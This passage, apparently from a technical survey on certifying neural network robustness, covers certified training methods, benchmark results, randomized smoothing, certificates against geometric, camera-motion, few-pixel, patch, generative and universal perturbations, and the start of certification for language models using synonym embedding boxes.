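Reducing a to 0.25 lowers the certified loss from 0.80 to 0.64. Interval analysis consists of additions, multiplications and ReLUs, so a training program can compute how L_ver changes with each weight, just as it does for an ordinary loss. Gradient descent then reduces a, even though nothing in the program specifies that a makes the intervals too wide.

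DiffAI, which Matthew Mirman, Timon Gehr and Martin Vechev published in 2018, trained networks through abstract transformers in this way. It used intervals and hybrid zonotopes, which handle affine layers exactly but fall back on intervals at unstable ReLUs. In the same year, Sven Gowal and colleagues showed that plain IBP works well if the training starts gently. The bounds of an untrained network are so wide that training on them at full strength is unstable. Gowal and colleagues therefore increased ε slowly from 0 over hundreds of passes through the training data, and used the loss

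κL + (1 − κ)L_ver

with κ falling from 1 to 0. Zhouxing Shi and colleagues later shortened this schedule by choosing initial weights that stop the intervals from exploding with depth.

CROWN-IBP (2020) gets tighter bounds by computing intervals for the hidden layers and then back-substituting once, from the output. Its computation grows linearly with depth, while full CROWN's grows quadratically. It usually shifts gradually to pure IBP during training.

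### Why looser bounds can train better networks

Training with tighter bounds usually produces worse certificates, even though tighter bounds prove more about a finished network. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same networks with five relaxations and also used each relaxation for certification. The table gives their results for a convolutional MNIST network at ε = 0.3. The tightness score summarises how many images each relaxation certifies across a range of radii on an ordinarily trained network. CROWN-IBP is used here without the shift to IBP.

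| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified after training | Loss is continuous | Sensitivity to weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals (IBP) | 0.73 | 86.8% | Yes | Low |
| Hybrid zonotopes | 1.76 | 83.7% | No | Low |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% | No | High |
| Zonotopes (DeepZ) | 3.00 | 69.8% | Yes | High |
| CROWN / DeepPoly | 3.36 | 70.2% | No | High |

IBP was best in five of six combinations of dataset and architecture. In the sixth, CROWN-IBP beat it by 0.7 percentage points.

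Training with hybrid zonotopes gives worse results than training with IBP, even though hybrid zonotope bounds are provably tighter than intervals and can certify every image that intervals certify on the same network. If training always found the best possible weights, hybrid zonotopes would do at least as well as IBP, so gradient descent must be finding worse weights with them. Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to the properties in the last two columns of the table.

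A network with one weight w shows the effect of a discontinuous loss:

y = ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x in [−1, 1]

For any w up to 1, the true minimum of y is 1, and the interval bound is also 1. For w ≤ 0, DeepPoly's area rule uses the lower line 0 ≤ ReLU(h), which gives the correct bound of 1. For w between 0 and 1, it uses h ≤ ReLU(h), which gives a bound of w. The bound therefore drops from 1 to 0 as w passes 0. Training that starts at w = 0.1 follows the gradient towards larger w, and the bound climbs slowly from 0.1, although moving w just below 0 would raise it to 1.

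Sensitivity describes how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If training moves the first layer's weights in a fixed direction by an amount δ, the IBP bounds are piecewise linear in δ. Zonotopes and CROWN use the slope u/(u − l), which divides the upper bound by the gap between the bounds, and these fractions compound with each layer. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the output bound can be a ratio of polynomials of degree up to 60,000. Such a function can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

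Jovanović and colleagues also tested the effect of continuity by deliberately loosening IBP. One version widened every interval by a constant 1 on each side before each ReLU. Other versions widened it by at most 1, but by an amount that jumped as the bounds changed. These versions were always tighter than the constant one. With few jumps they certified more images (81.8% compared with 80.0%), but with the most frequent jumps they certified only 57.0%. This is good evidence that discontinuity can outweigh tightness. In attempts to repair the tighter relaxations, removing one problem usually made another worse, and none of the repaired versions beat IBP.

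Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, smoothed the loss instead. They minimised its average over small random changes to the weights, which turns a sudden drop into a slope. On a small CIFAR-10 network, this reversed the ranking at ε = 2/255:

| Training | IBP, 2/255 | DeepPoly, 2/255 | IBP, 8/255 | DeepPoly, 8/255 |
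|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradients | 37.69% | 36.72% | 25.72% | 22.97% |
| Smoothed loss | 34.09% | 38.95% | 21.75% | 22.19% |

The smoothed method estimates gradients from random samples, which is less efficient and probably explains why IBP got worse when trained this way. At 8/255, plain IBP with ordinary gradients still gave the best result, so continuity and sensitivity may not be the whole explanation. Balauca and colleagues suggest that large radii require IBP's heavy restraint on the weights. A faster version of their method also beat the leading IBP-based methods on five-layer networks at small radii, but DeepPoly takes too much computation to train CNN-7.

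### Mixing attacks with bounds

IBP training makes intervals tight by shrinking weights. This was harmless in the small network because x₁ does not affect the predicted class. In an image classifier, shrinking weights can remove features it uses to classify correctly, which lowers standard accuracy.

Newer methods constrain the network less by training on a loss that may be lower than the true worst case. The certificates are still sound, because a sound verifier checks the whole perturbation set after training.

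SABR, which Mark Müller and colleagues introduced in 2023, computes intervals for only a small part of the perturbation set. It runs an attack, places a small box around the resulting point, moves the box if necessary to keep it inside the perturbation set, and propagates it through the network. In the example with a = 1 and ε = 0.2, the attack moves x₂ to 0.1. After the move, a box of radius 0.05 covers x₂ from 0.1 to 0.2. This box gives an interval bound of 0.1 on the margin, compared with −0.2 for the full set, and a loss of 0.64.

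MTL-IBP (2024) computes an adversarial loss and an IBP loss separately and mixes them:

L_MTL = (1 − α)L_adv + αL_ver

Here α is a mixing weight between 0 and 1, where 0 gives adversarial training and 1 gives pure IBP. In the example, α = 0.5 gives a loss of 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.70. The best values can be much smaller than this. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) varied the weight in a similar loss between 0.0005 and 0.05 on TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes. Lowering it raised standard accuracy. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then fell sharply once the IBP term became too weak to keep the network verifiable.

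### How much progress is real

Every certified training method can trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy, so comparing methods at a single setting each can mislead. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tried 300 settings per method on each benchmark. They kept a setting only if no other setting of that method was at least as good on both measures and better on one. The settings they kept form the method's Pareto front.

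The table compares settings from those fronts with the results in CTBench, an earlier benchmark that had already retuned the methods. Each cell gives standard accuracy followed by certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Method | 2/255, CTBench | 2/255, retuned | 8/255, CTBench | 8/255, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 52.47 / 34.41 |
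| SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 80.15 / 64.44 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 56.06 / 34.26 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 54.18 / 35.27 |

At 2/255, the newer methods are clearly better, although CROWN-IBP is much stronger than its earlier tuning had shown. At 8/255, certified accuracy has hardly changed since 2018, and all four methods contribute settings to the combined Pareto front. Kaulen and colleagues trained each setting only once during the search, so they treat differences of up to half a percentage point as noise.

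They also criticise the common practice of choosing settings by their results on the test images, though they followed it themselves to keep their figures comparable. When they chose settings on separate images instead, every front at 2/255 became worse, so published accuracies in this field are probably somewhat too high for new images.

The networks behind the certified-training benchmark in the 2026 verification competition are stronger still at 2/255. Ladner and colleagues report these results for MTL-IBP:

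| Dataset and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% |

The wide network's 60.28% may be too low, because it had the most timeouts.

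### Learning from a robust teacher

Adversarially trained networks are more accurate than certified ones, and two methods from 2026 are designed to transfer some of that accuracy to certified networks. Both use distillation, in which a student network is trained to imitate a teacher. The teacher is an adversarially trained CNN-7, and the student is a CNN-7 that also trains on IBP bounds.

De Palma's method, CC-Dist, makes the student's features (the values entering its last layer) resemble the teacher's. It penalises the largest difference within a range that mixes the student's features under attack with their interval bounds. The rest of the loss is CC-IBP, a close relative of MTL-IBP that mixes the scores instead of the losses. Averaged over six runs, distillation changed the results as follows:

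| Dataset and ε | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83% → 81.59% | 63.51% → 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13% → 55.18% | 34.89% → 35.05% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31% → 43.86% | 26.45% → 27.61% |

The gain in certified accuracy at 8/255 is within the noise.

AD-CERT, from Melis and colleagues, instead trains the student to match the teacher's output probabilities. Its loss has the same form as MTL-IBP's, but the adversarial part measures how far the student's probabilities on an attacked image are from the teacher's on the original. An ordinary adversarial loss keeps falling as the margin grows, whereas a teacher that assigns 70% to "cat" and 20% to "dog" sets a finite target for the difference between their scores, log(0.7/0.2) = 1.25. The student must train on attacked images. One that copied a robust teacher only on unaltered images reached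 81.32% standard accuracy, but 0.52% under AutoAttack at 8/255.

AD-CERT certified 65.08% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 and 35.84% at 8/255, with standard accuracies of 79.21% and 53.69%. In a direct comparison at 2/255, Melis and colleagues measured 65.20% certified accuracy for AD-CERT and 59.80% for CC-Dist. That comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because they used settings tuned for AD-CERT, and CC-Dist reached 64.60% in De Palma's own experiments.

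The competition's CNN-7 for 2/255 was trained without a teacher, yet it beats both distilled networks on both measures. Careful tuning therefore seems to matter at least as much as distillation, although some of the CNN-7's lead could come from tuning on the test images.

### The gap to empirical robustness

At 8/255, a better verifier would certify only slightly more images for the competition's CNN-7. The verifier certified 35.49% of the images and timed out on 1.34%. The network fails on the rest, so even a perfect verifier could certify at most 36.83%.

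De Palma's adversarially trained CNN-7 kept 41.62% accuracy under AutoAttack, and its standard accuracy was 21 points higher than the certified network's. Larger networks widen the gap. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues used a much larger network and synthetic training images to reach 74% under AutoAttack at 8/255, about twice the best certified accuracy of a ReLU network. A stronger attack might lower that 74%, and nobody can currently prove how much of it would remain under every possible attack.

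At 2/255 the gap is much smaller. The competition network has a certified accuracy of 66.04%, while De Palma's adversarially trained one has 73.26% under AutoAttack.

SortNet, a different architecture, does better at the larger radius. It is built so that no score can change by more than the largest change to any input value. As in Murray's certifier, a large enough margin therefore proves robustness, and here the margin must exceed 2ε. Melis and colleagues list SortNet's certified accuracy at 8/255 as 40.39%, almost five points above the ReLU networks. At 2/255, however, it reaches only 56.94%. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have a fundamental limitation at large radii.

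### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. Because it doesn't analyse the network's layers, it works for networks far too large for bound propagation. The certificate applies to the majority-vote classifier, called the smoothed model, and not to the original network.

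The vote is stable because the noisy copies of two nearby inputs largely overlap. Suppose the network answers "cat" with probability p on noisy copies of x. For an input at Euclidean distance d from x, the probability of "cat" is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. "Cat" keeps its majority as long as this exceeds 0.5, which gives the certified radius

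R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

For p = 0.9 and σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. At distance 0.25, the probability of "cat" could fall to 0.61, which is still a majority.

Since p is unknown, the method estimates it by sampling. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), a typical procedure for CIFAR-10 uses 100 noisy copies to choose the class and another 10,000 to compute a lower bound on p, which has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. The smoothed model abstains if this bound is below 0.5. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the bound is only 0.9993, which limits the radius to 0.80.

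Certifying one image this way takes 10,100 runs of the network, while interval analysis takes about as much computation as two. The network also has to be trained on noisy images, or it will misclassify too many of the copies.

Smoothing works best for Euclidean distance, so its percentages are not directly comparable with those above. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Changing each by 2/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 0.43, and changing each by 8/255 moves it 1.74. With σ = 0.25, certifying a radius of 1.74 would take trillions of noisy samples, all classified the same way. More noise would extend the radius but hide more of the image. A Euclidean certificate of radius 0.43 also covers some attacks that a 2/255 certificate does not, such as changing a single value by 0.4.

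### What each defence promises a user

Tests on an adversarially trained network provide evidence that known attacks usually fail, but someone may still find an attack that works, even on the same images.

For a network with certified training, each certificate rules out every attack within the stated perturbation set, provided that the verifier is sound for the deployed system. The user has to run the verifier on each new photograph to get its certificate. If the verifier proves that the network's answer is constant within radius ε of the received photograph, an attacker limited to ε cannot have changed that answer, because the original photograph lies inside the certified region. The answer may still be wrong if the network misclassifies the original too.

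This kind of check has to be fast, which changes the ranking of the training methods. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks with published settings and verified them using only CROWN, the IBP network had a certified accuracy of 53.21% at 2/255 and the MTL-IBP network 50.09%. MTL-IBP's advantage in certified accuracy depends on a slow complete verifier, but its standard accuracy is still much higher, at 80.04% compared with 67.35% for IBP.

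Randomized smoothing gives a certificate that holds with high probability. With a failure chance of 0.1% per image, an average of up to ten in 10,000 certificates could be wrong. The user must also deploy the majority vote, because a single run of the underlying network has no guarantee. Jovanović and colleagues consider the extra computation for each prediction a reason not to use smoothing in some applications.

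## Image attacks beyond small pixel changes

Most of the certificates so far assume an attacker who can change every pixel of an image, but only slightly. Researchers disagree about whether a guarantee against this attacker offers real protection. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) argue that any network in a security-critical system should have at least this guarantee. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that today's certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security".

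### The dispute over norm-ball certificates

Mangal and colleagues start from two common objections to the small-ε threat model. The first is that it is too weak, because real attackers don't keep to a small ε. Researchers have fooled face recognition with specially made eyeglasses, and have made classifiers read stop signs as speed limits by attaching patches to the signs. The second is that it is too strong, because it lets the attacker set every pixel, which someone with a sticker cannot do.

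Mangal and colleagues give three main replies. First, a network that changes its answer because of invisible noise is unsafe, whatever else it can withstand. Second, nobody can formally define when two images look alike to a person, and if a second network judged the likeness, an attacker might fool both networks at once. Third, the methods also work for other attacks. For example, a verifier can start from the interval of rotation angles between −10° and 10°, even though the rotated images themselves don't form a norm ball.

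Cullen and colleagues argue that users will misinterpret certificates. A certificate gives a distance, the certified radius, within which the network's answer stays the same, whether or not that answer is right, so an image that someone has already attacked can also have a certificate. An attacker who sees the certified radius also learns where not to search. In their view, users get reliable information only when there is no certificate.

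The two sides mostly agree on the mathematics. Cullen and colleagues accept that the certificate holds against attackers who stay within ε. The main disagreement is about how often attackers stay within that limit.

Small ℓ∞ balls usually don't contain geometric changes. Shifting a sharp black-and-white edge by one pixel changes some pixels from 0 to 1, so only a ball of radius at least 1 contains the shifted image. But even at radius 0.5, a network can't be robust around images of two different classes, because both balls contain the uniform grey image and the network assigns that image only one class. Covering stronger attacks therefore requires perturbation sets that fit them more closely.

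### Rotation, scaling and shear

As the angle of rotation varies, the rotated image traces a curve through the space of all images. To compute a pixel of the rotated image, a program finds the matching point in the original. That point usually falls between pixels, so the program takes a weighted average of the four nearest pixels (bilinear interpolation).

The simplest verifier passes an interval of angles through each step of this calculation. The intervals widen at every sine, cosine and product, and they don't record that all pixels share one angle. For example, suppose a white pixel on a black background moves right by a fraction t of a pixel. The original pixel then has the value 1 − t and the pixel to its right has the value t. These values always add up to 1, but separate intervals allow any sum from 0 to 2.

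In 2019, Balunović, Baader and colleagues, in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced DeepG, which bounds each pixel by two straight lines as a function of the angle. For the moving pixel, both lines coincide with the true value and the sum stays exactly 1. In general, DeepG finds the lower line in three steps. Their example is one pixel of a handwritten digit that rotates by an angle φ between 0 and π/4 (45°):

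1. Sample some angles and fit the closest line below the sampled values. At φ = 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, the pixel has the values 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. The best line is 1.07 − 0.9φ. It may still rise above the true curve between the samples.
2. Bound the largest violation. If the gap between line and curve changes by at most L per unit of angle, then on a piece of width w it exceeds its value at the midpoint by at most Lw/2. DeepG splits the pieces with the worst bounds until the answer is accurate enough. Here the violation is at most 0.10.
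3. Lower the line by that amount. The result, 0.97 − 0.9φ, is sound for every angle in the range.

The upper line works the same way, and a verifier such as DeepPoly then propagates both lines through the network. This still loses some precision, because the verifier lets each pixel vary between its two lines independently of the others. Pixel values change nonlinearly with the angle, so the gap between the lines grows with the range of angles. Verifiers therefore split the range into small intervals and prove each one separately.

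DeepG's fitting and splitting are slow. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, replaced both with direct formulas in a tool called Super-DeepG. They proved that the best line in step 1 always touches at least one sample, so the program can compute the best line through each sample and keep the best of these. For step 2 it uses a fixed grid. A GPU can then process all the pixels at once. The table gives results for the first 100 test images, on networks with adversarial training:

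| Dataset and change | Correct on original images | Certified, DeepG | Certified, Super-DeepG | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to ±30° | 98% | 98% | 98% | 211 s → 0.40 s |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to ±10° | 74% | 65% | 65% | 2,390 s → 1.90 s |
| CIFAR-10, scaling | 79% | 69% | 75% | 248 s → 0.20 s |
| CIFAR-10, shear | 72% | 69% | 69% | 278 s → 0.18 s |

DeepG ran on an ordinary processor, so the hardware accounts for part of the speedup.

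For rotations up to ±10°, Super-DeepG certified 65% of the CIFAR-10 images after cutting the range of angles into 20 pieces. FGV, a fast verifier that uses intervals, certified 23% with a million pieces, and ten million gave no improvement. Some of this difference may come from the analysis of the network itself, where Super-DeepG also uses linear bounds.

*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) tightens the pixel bounds by using several lines instead of one. When MNIST rotations were split into 6° pieces, this certified 91% of images, compared with 86% for Super-DeepG. But with 1° pieces, Super-DeepG certified 98%, which is every image the network classifies correctly, and was still much faster. With only one angle to split, using bounds that are quick to compute on many short pieces works better than using slower bounds on a few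 long ones.

Intervals do much better on networks trained for them. In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) built FGV to be fast enough for certified training. For each batch of images, their method picks a random angle, bounds the network's outputs on a small interval around it, and adds the resulting loss to the ordinary one. Over many batches, these intervals cover the full range. In the tests by Cohen and colleagues, FGV certified such a network on 63.2% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for rotations within ±10°. The network's standard accuracy was 80.5%.

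On TinyImageNet, the network trained this way had a certified accuracy of 13.1% for rotations up to ±5°. Super-DeepG certified 18% of the first 100 images on another network that had no geometric training. That figure is uncertain because the sample is small, but it suggests that better bounds can sometimes replace such training.

### Camera motion

When a camera changes position, nearby objects shift more in the picture than distant ones, but distance makes no difference if the camera only turns. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) extends the DeepG approach to flat objects such as road signs and runways. Two views of the same flat surface are related by a homography, a formula that maps each point in one image to a point in the other.

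If the camera turns sideways by an angle ψ, a pixel in the central column takes its value from a point displaced horizontally by

f tan ψ

where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 100, a turn of 1° moves this point by 1.7 pixels and a turn of 5° by 8.7. For other pixels, the formula divides by a quantity that depends on ψ, and the limit L from step 2 would fail if that quantity reached 0. Durand and colleagues found that this happens only at angles of 72° or more.

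The tests used networks from earlier verification competitions and 100 images per dataset, with each angle ranging from 0° to 5°. The traffic signs come from GTSRB, a German dataset.

| Camera rotation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll (tilting sideways) | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch (up or down) | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw (left or right) | 25% | 7% | 0% |

A network that judges whether a runway is visible did little better. Only 16% of its test images were certified for camera movements of 10 cm, and only 1% for rotations of 1°.

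A missing certificate does not prove that a counterexample exists, although Durand and colleagues describe these results as vulnerabilities. On MNIST, the certified share fell from 76% for a yaw of up to 1° to 25% at 5° and 0% at 10°. Wider ranges also make the pixel bounds looser, and Durand and colleagues recommend splitting the ranges into smaller intervals. Some of the traffic-sign queries also timed out.

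Scenes with depth are harder to certify. The MetaRoom benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues include in the 2026 competition, uses indoor scenes reconstructed as dense clouds of points. Networks sort colour images of 32 by 56 pixels into 20 classes while the camera moves by about 0.01 mm or turns by about 0.00025 degrees. The 10 cm movements in the runway test are 10,000 times larger. The benchmark gives the verifier a lower and an upper bound for each pixel. These bounds don't record that a single movement causes all the changes, so they also allow many images that the camera could never take.

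*Abstract Rendering* (2025) computes bounds on all the images a camera can take from a continuous range of positions. It represents a scene with Gaussian splats, which are semi-transparent 3D blobs. A pixel's colour depends on the blobs' front-to-back order. If the camera's position is uncertain, several orders may be possible, and simply merging them gives very loose bounds.

### A few pixels changed without limit

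In a few-pixel attack, the attacker chooses a few pixels and gives them any values. A 784-pixel image has about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ sets of four pixels. Each set defines a simple box, in which those four pixels range from 0 to 1 and the rest stay fixed, but there are far too many boxes to verify one by one. A single box around all of them would contain every possible image.

Calzone, a verifier by Yuval Shapira and colleagues, reduces the work by using covering designs. A covering design is a collection of larger sets, called blocks, such that every small set lies inside at least one block. For example, four pixels A, B, C and D form six pairs, but the three blocks ABC, ABD and BCD contain all six. If the network is robust when all the pixels in a block can change, it is also robust when only some of them can.

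A larger block covers more sets but is harder to prove. Calzone tests sample blocks to estimate how often proofs succeed and how long they take, and chooses the sizes with the lowest expected total time. When a proof fails, it covers the block with smaller blocks and tries again. If a block has only as many pixels as the attacker may change, Calzone sends it to an exact integer programming solver. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) introduces CoVerD, which allows blocks of different sizes in one design. These designs can be too large for memory, so CoVerD generates the blocks as it needs them.

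A box around a block is looser than necessary. Suppose an attacker may change two of four pixels, and under a linear bound, changing each pixel reduces the margin by at most 5, 4, 3 and 1 respectively. The box allows all four to change at once, for a total reduction of 13, but the attacker can achieve at most 5 + 4 = 9. Counting only the two largest reductions gives the exact minimum of the linear bound, even though the perturbation set is not convex.

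*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) builds a branch-and-bound search on this calculation. Each subproblem specifies a group of pixels and how many of the changes must fall inside it. If at least one of the two changes must hit the third or fourth pixel, the largest reduction becomes 3 + 5 = 8. FocusBranch can split a subproblem with a covering design or by fixing one more changed pixel. It first tests sample subproblems to choose a starting point.

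The next table totals Deng and colleagues' results for 11 networks with 384 to 4,504 neurons, each tested on 100 images of digits or clothing. The best earlier verifier is a version of CoVerD that also adds only the largest contributions. Each tool had 30 minutes per image.

| Pixels the attacker may change | Images without a known attack | Proved by the best earlier verifier | Proved by FocusBranch |
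|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 940 | 940 | 940 |
| 4 | 849 | 782 | 839 |
| 5 | 740 | 375 | 641 |
| 6 | 646 | 131 | 367 |

With five pixels, FocusBranch therefore reaches a certified accuracy of 58% over all 1,100 images. Some of its advantage comes from bounding many subproblems at once on a GPU, which the earlier tool can't do. Larger networks remain difficult. On a convolutional MNIST network with 34,688 neurons, FocusBranch proved eight of nine images robust for three pixels, taking 13 minutes on average. On a CIFAR-10 network with 4,852 neurons, it proved robustness for four of the five images that had no known attack.

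### Patches

A patch attack can set the pixels in a connected area of the image to any values, as a sticker would. The attacker controls more pixels than in a few-pixel attack, but has far fewer ways to choose them. A patch of 5 by 5 pixels fits into a 28 by 28 image in 24 × 24 = 576 positions, so a verifier can check every position.

Each patch position gives an exact box. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) contrasts this with geometric changes, for which no such simple formula exists. The total change that a box allows can also be small. If a neuron is connected to every pixel of a 784-pixel image by weights of 1 or −1, changing every pixel by up to 0.1 can move the neuron's value by up to 78.4 in either direction. A 25-pixel patch can move it by at most 25, because no pixel changes by more than 1.

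*Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020) applies IBP to these boxes for both training and certification. According to *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022), its certified accuracy was higher than the accuracy of two earlier, uncertified defences under attack. This is a strong result because a stronger attack could lower the earlier defences' accuracy but not the certified accuracy.

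The survey also describes de-randomised smoothing, by Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi, which does not propagate bounds through the network. In one version, the network classifies many narrow strips of the image separately, and the most common answer wins. Suppose the image is 32 pixels wide and a strip 4 pixels wide starts at every column, wrapping around at the edge. A patch 5 pixels wide touches at most 8 strips. If it changes all 8 votes from the winner to the runner-up, the lead shrinks by 16, so a lead of more than 16 votes proves that no such patch can change the result. The guarantee is certain because the program counts every strip instead of sampling. As with randomized smoothing, the guarantee applies only to the vote. The network also has to recognise objects from narrow strips.

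### Changes described by a generative model

A generative network can learn from examples how to make image changes that have no known formula, such as turning a face from left to right or adding snow to a street. The network turns a short list of numbers, called the latent code, into an image, and moving gradually from one code to another changes the image gradually. The perturbation set is all the images along the way.

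The codes form a straight line, but the images usually don't. Consider a tiny generator with one input t between −1 and 1 and two output pixels:

p₁ = ReLU(t)

p₂ = ReLU(−t)

As t increases, the image moves from (0, 1) to (0, 0) and then to (1, 0). Any convex set that contains both endpoints also contains (0.5, 0.5), an image the generator never produces. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) explain in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* that verifiers based on convex relaxations fail on such sets for this reason.

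An exact method can keep the path as two straight segments, but each further ReLU layer can break them into more pieces. Mirman and colleagues' verifier, ApproxLine, keeps some segments exact and encloses others in boxes. This union of simple shapes can follow a bent path much more closely than one convex shape can.

*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) presents GCert, which joins the generator and the classifier into one network and runs existing verifiers on it, with a small region of latent codes as the input. Generators usually end in a smooth function that keeps pixel values in range. GCert replaces that function with ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)), which network B computed in the earlier comparison of two equivalent networks. This keeps the generator piecewise linear, so a verifier can trace the set of images exactly.

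The same approach can cover a learned distribution shift, such as the difference between clear and foggy photographs. The certificate covers only images that the generator can produce, so it doesn't apply to real fog that looks different from the generator's fog. Mangal and colleagues raise a similar problem with using a network to judge whether two images look alike.

### One perturbation for many inputs

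A universal perturbation is a single change that an attacker adds to many different inputs. It can be more realistic than a separate attack on each image, because an attacker could prepare it in advance, while computing a new perturbation for every video frame may take too long.

Certifying each input separately is too pessimistic here. The small network from the introduction computes h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) for class A and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) for class B. Take two inputs, (1, 0.3) of class A and (1, −0.3) of class B, and let the attacker change each component by up to 0.35. If δ is the change to x₂, the margins of the correct classes are

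first input: 0.6 + 2δ

second input: 0.6 − 2δ

Each margin can fall to −0.1, so neither input has a certificate. But the first attack needs δ = −0.35 and the second needs δ = 0.35. The two margins always add up to 1.2, so at least one is 0.6 or more, and no single change fools both inputs.

Relational verification proves properties of this kind, which involve several executions of a network. Singh and colleagues describe an early method that computes linear bounds for each input separately, then uses an integer programming solver to require the same δ for all inputs. This is enough for the small example, but it loses precision in deeper networks because it relates the executions only at the input.

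RaVeN, which Debangshu Banerjee and colleagues published in 2024, also bounds the difference between corresponding neurons in two executions of the network, at every layer. Suppose the input to a ReLU lies between −2 and 2 in one execution and is always 0.1 higher in the other. Separate intervals for the two outputs allow a difference from −2 to 2.1. But a ReLU never reverses or enlarges a difference, so the true range is 0 to 0.1. RaVeN passes these constraints on differences to an integer programming solver, along with ordinary bounds for each execution.

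The number of integer variables per execution doesn't grow with the size of the network, but RaVeN needs constraints for every pair of executions. Ten inputs form 45 pairs and 50 inputs form 1,225. RACoon avoids most of this work by tuning multipliers with gradient descent, much as β-CROWN does. In the small example, giving each margin a weight of 0.5 yields

0.5(0.6 + 2δ) + 0.5(0.6 − 2δ) = 0.6

The weighted sum is positive for every δ, so the two margins can't both be negative. RACoon searches for such weights and for bounds on the hidden neurons that work for all the executions at once. A later verifier, RABBit, adds case splitting for problems where these bounds are too loose.

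Relational verifiers can also prove, for example, that a network for estimating house prices never assigns a lower price to a house with more rooms if everything else is equal, or that a compressed network gives the same answers as the original on a given set of inputs.

Certified training can also take advantage of the weaker attacker. A perturbation that fools only one image is not much of a universal attack, so a method called CITRUS trains each image against perturbations that work on other images in the same batch. It propagates small boxes around those perturbations, as SABR does for ordinary attacks. Singh and colleagues report these results, where certified accuracy is a proven lower bound on average accuracy when the attacker adds one perturbation to all images:

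| Dataset and ε | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy against universal perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.04% | 95.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 63.12% | 39.88% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 35.62% | 26.27% |

On CIFAR-10, the competition's CNN-7 for the same radius reaches 57.19% standard accuracy and 35.49% certified accuracy against attacks tailored to each image. Assuming a universal attacker seems to raise both accuracies by about five percentage points, though the networks and training methods also differ. The higher certified accuracy no longer holds if attackers can adapt to each image.

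## Changes to text and the certification of language models

Text changes in discrete steps, unlike an image, whose pixels can be made slightly brighter. An attacker replaces, inserts or deletes words, or rewrites a whole sentence. A language model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. Everything after the lookup is arithmetic on continuous values, so a verifier can start from a set of embeddings much as it starts from a set of images.

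### Synonyms as boxes of embeddings

Suppose an attacker may replace each word of a ten-word sentence with any of five synonyms. Counting the original, each word has six options, so there are 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176 possible sentences. Checking them all at 1,000 sentences per second takes about 17 hours. For a twenty-word sentence, it takes more than 100,000 years.

Interval analysis replaces the list with one box per word. For each coordinate of the embedding, the verifier keeps the lowest and highest value among the six candidates. If each embedding has 64 coordinates, 640 intervals cover all 60 million sentences, because the analysis lets every position vary independently.

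The boxes also contain points that stand for no word. Take two synonyms with two-dimensional embeddings:

film = (1, 0.2)

movie = (0.8, 0.6)

The smallest box around them is [0.8, 1] × [0.2, 0.6]. Its corner (1, 0.6) has the first coordinate of "film" and the second of "movie", and no text produces it. If a neuron adds the two coordinates, its true value is 1.2 or 1.4, but the box gives [1.0, 1.6]. A zonotope does better here. With one noise symbol e,

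x₁ = 0.9 − 0.1e, x₂ = 0.4 + 0.2e

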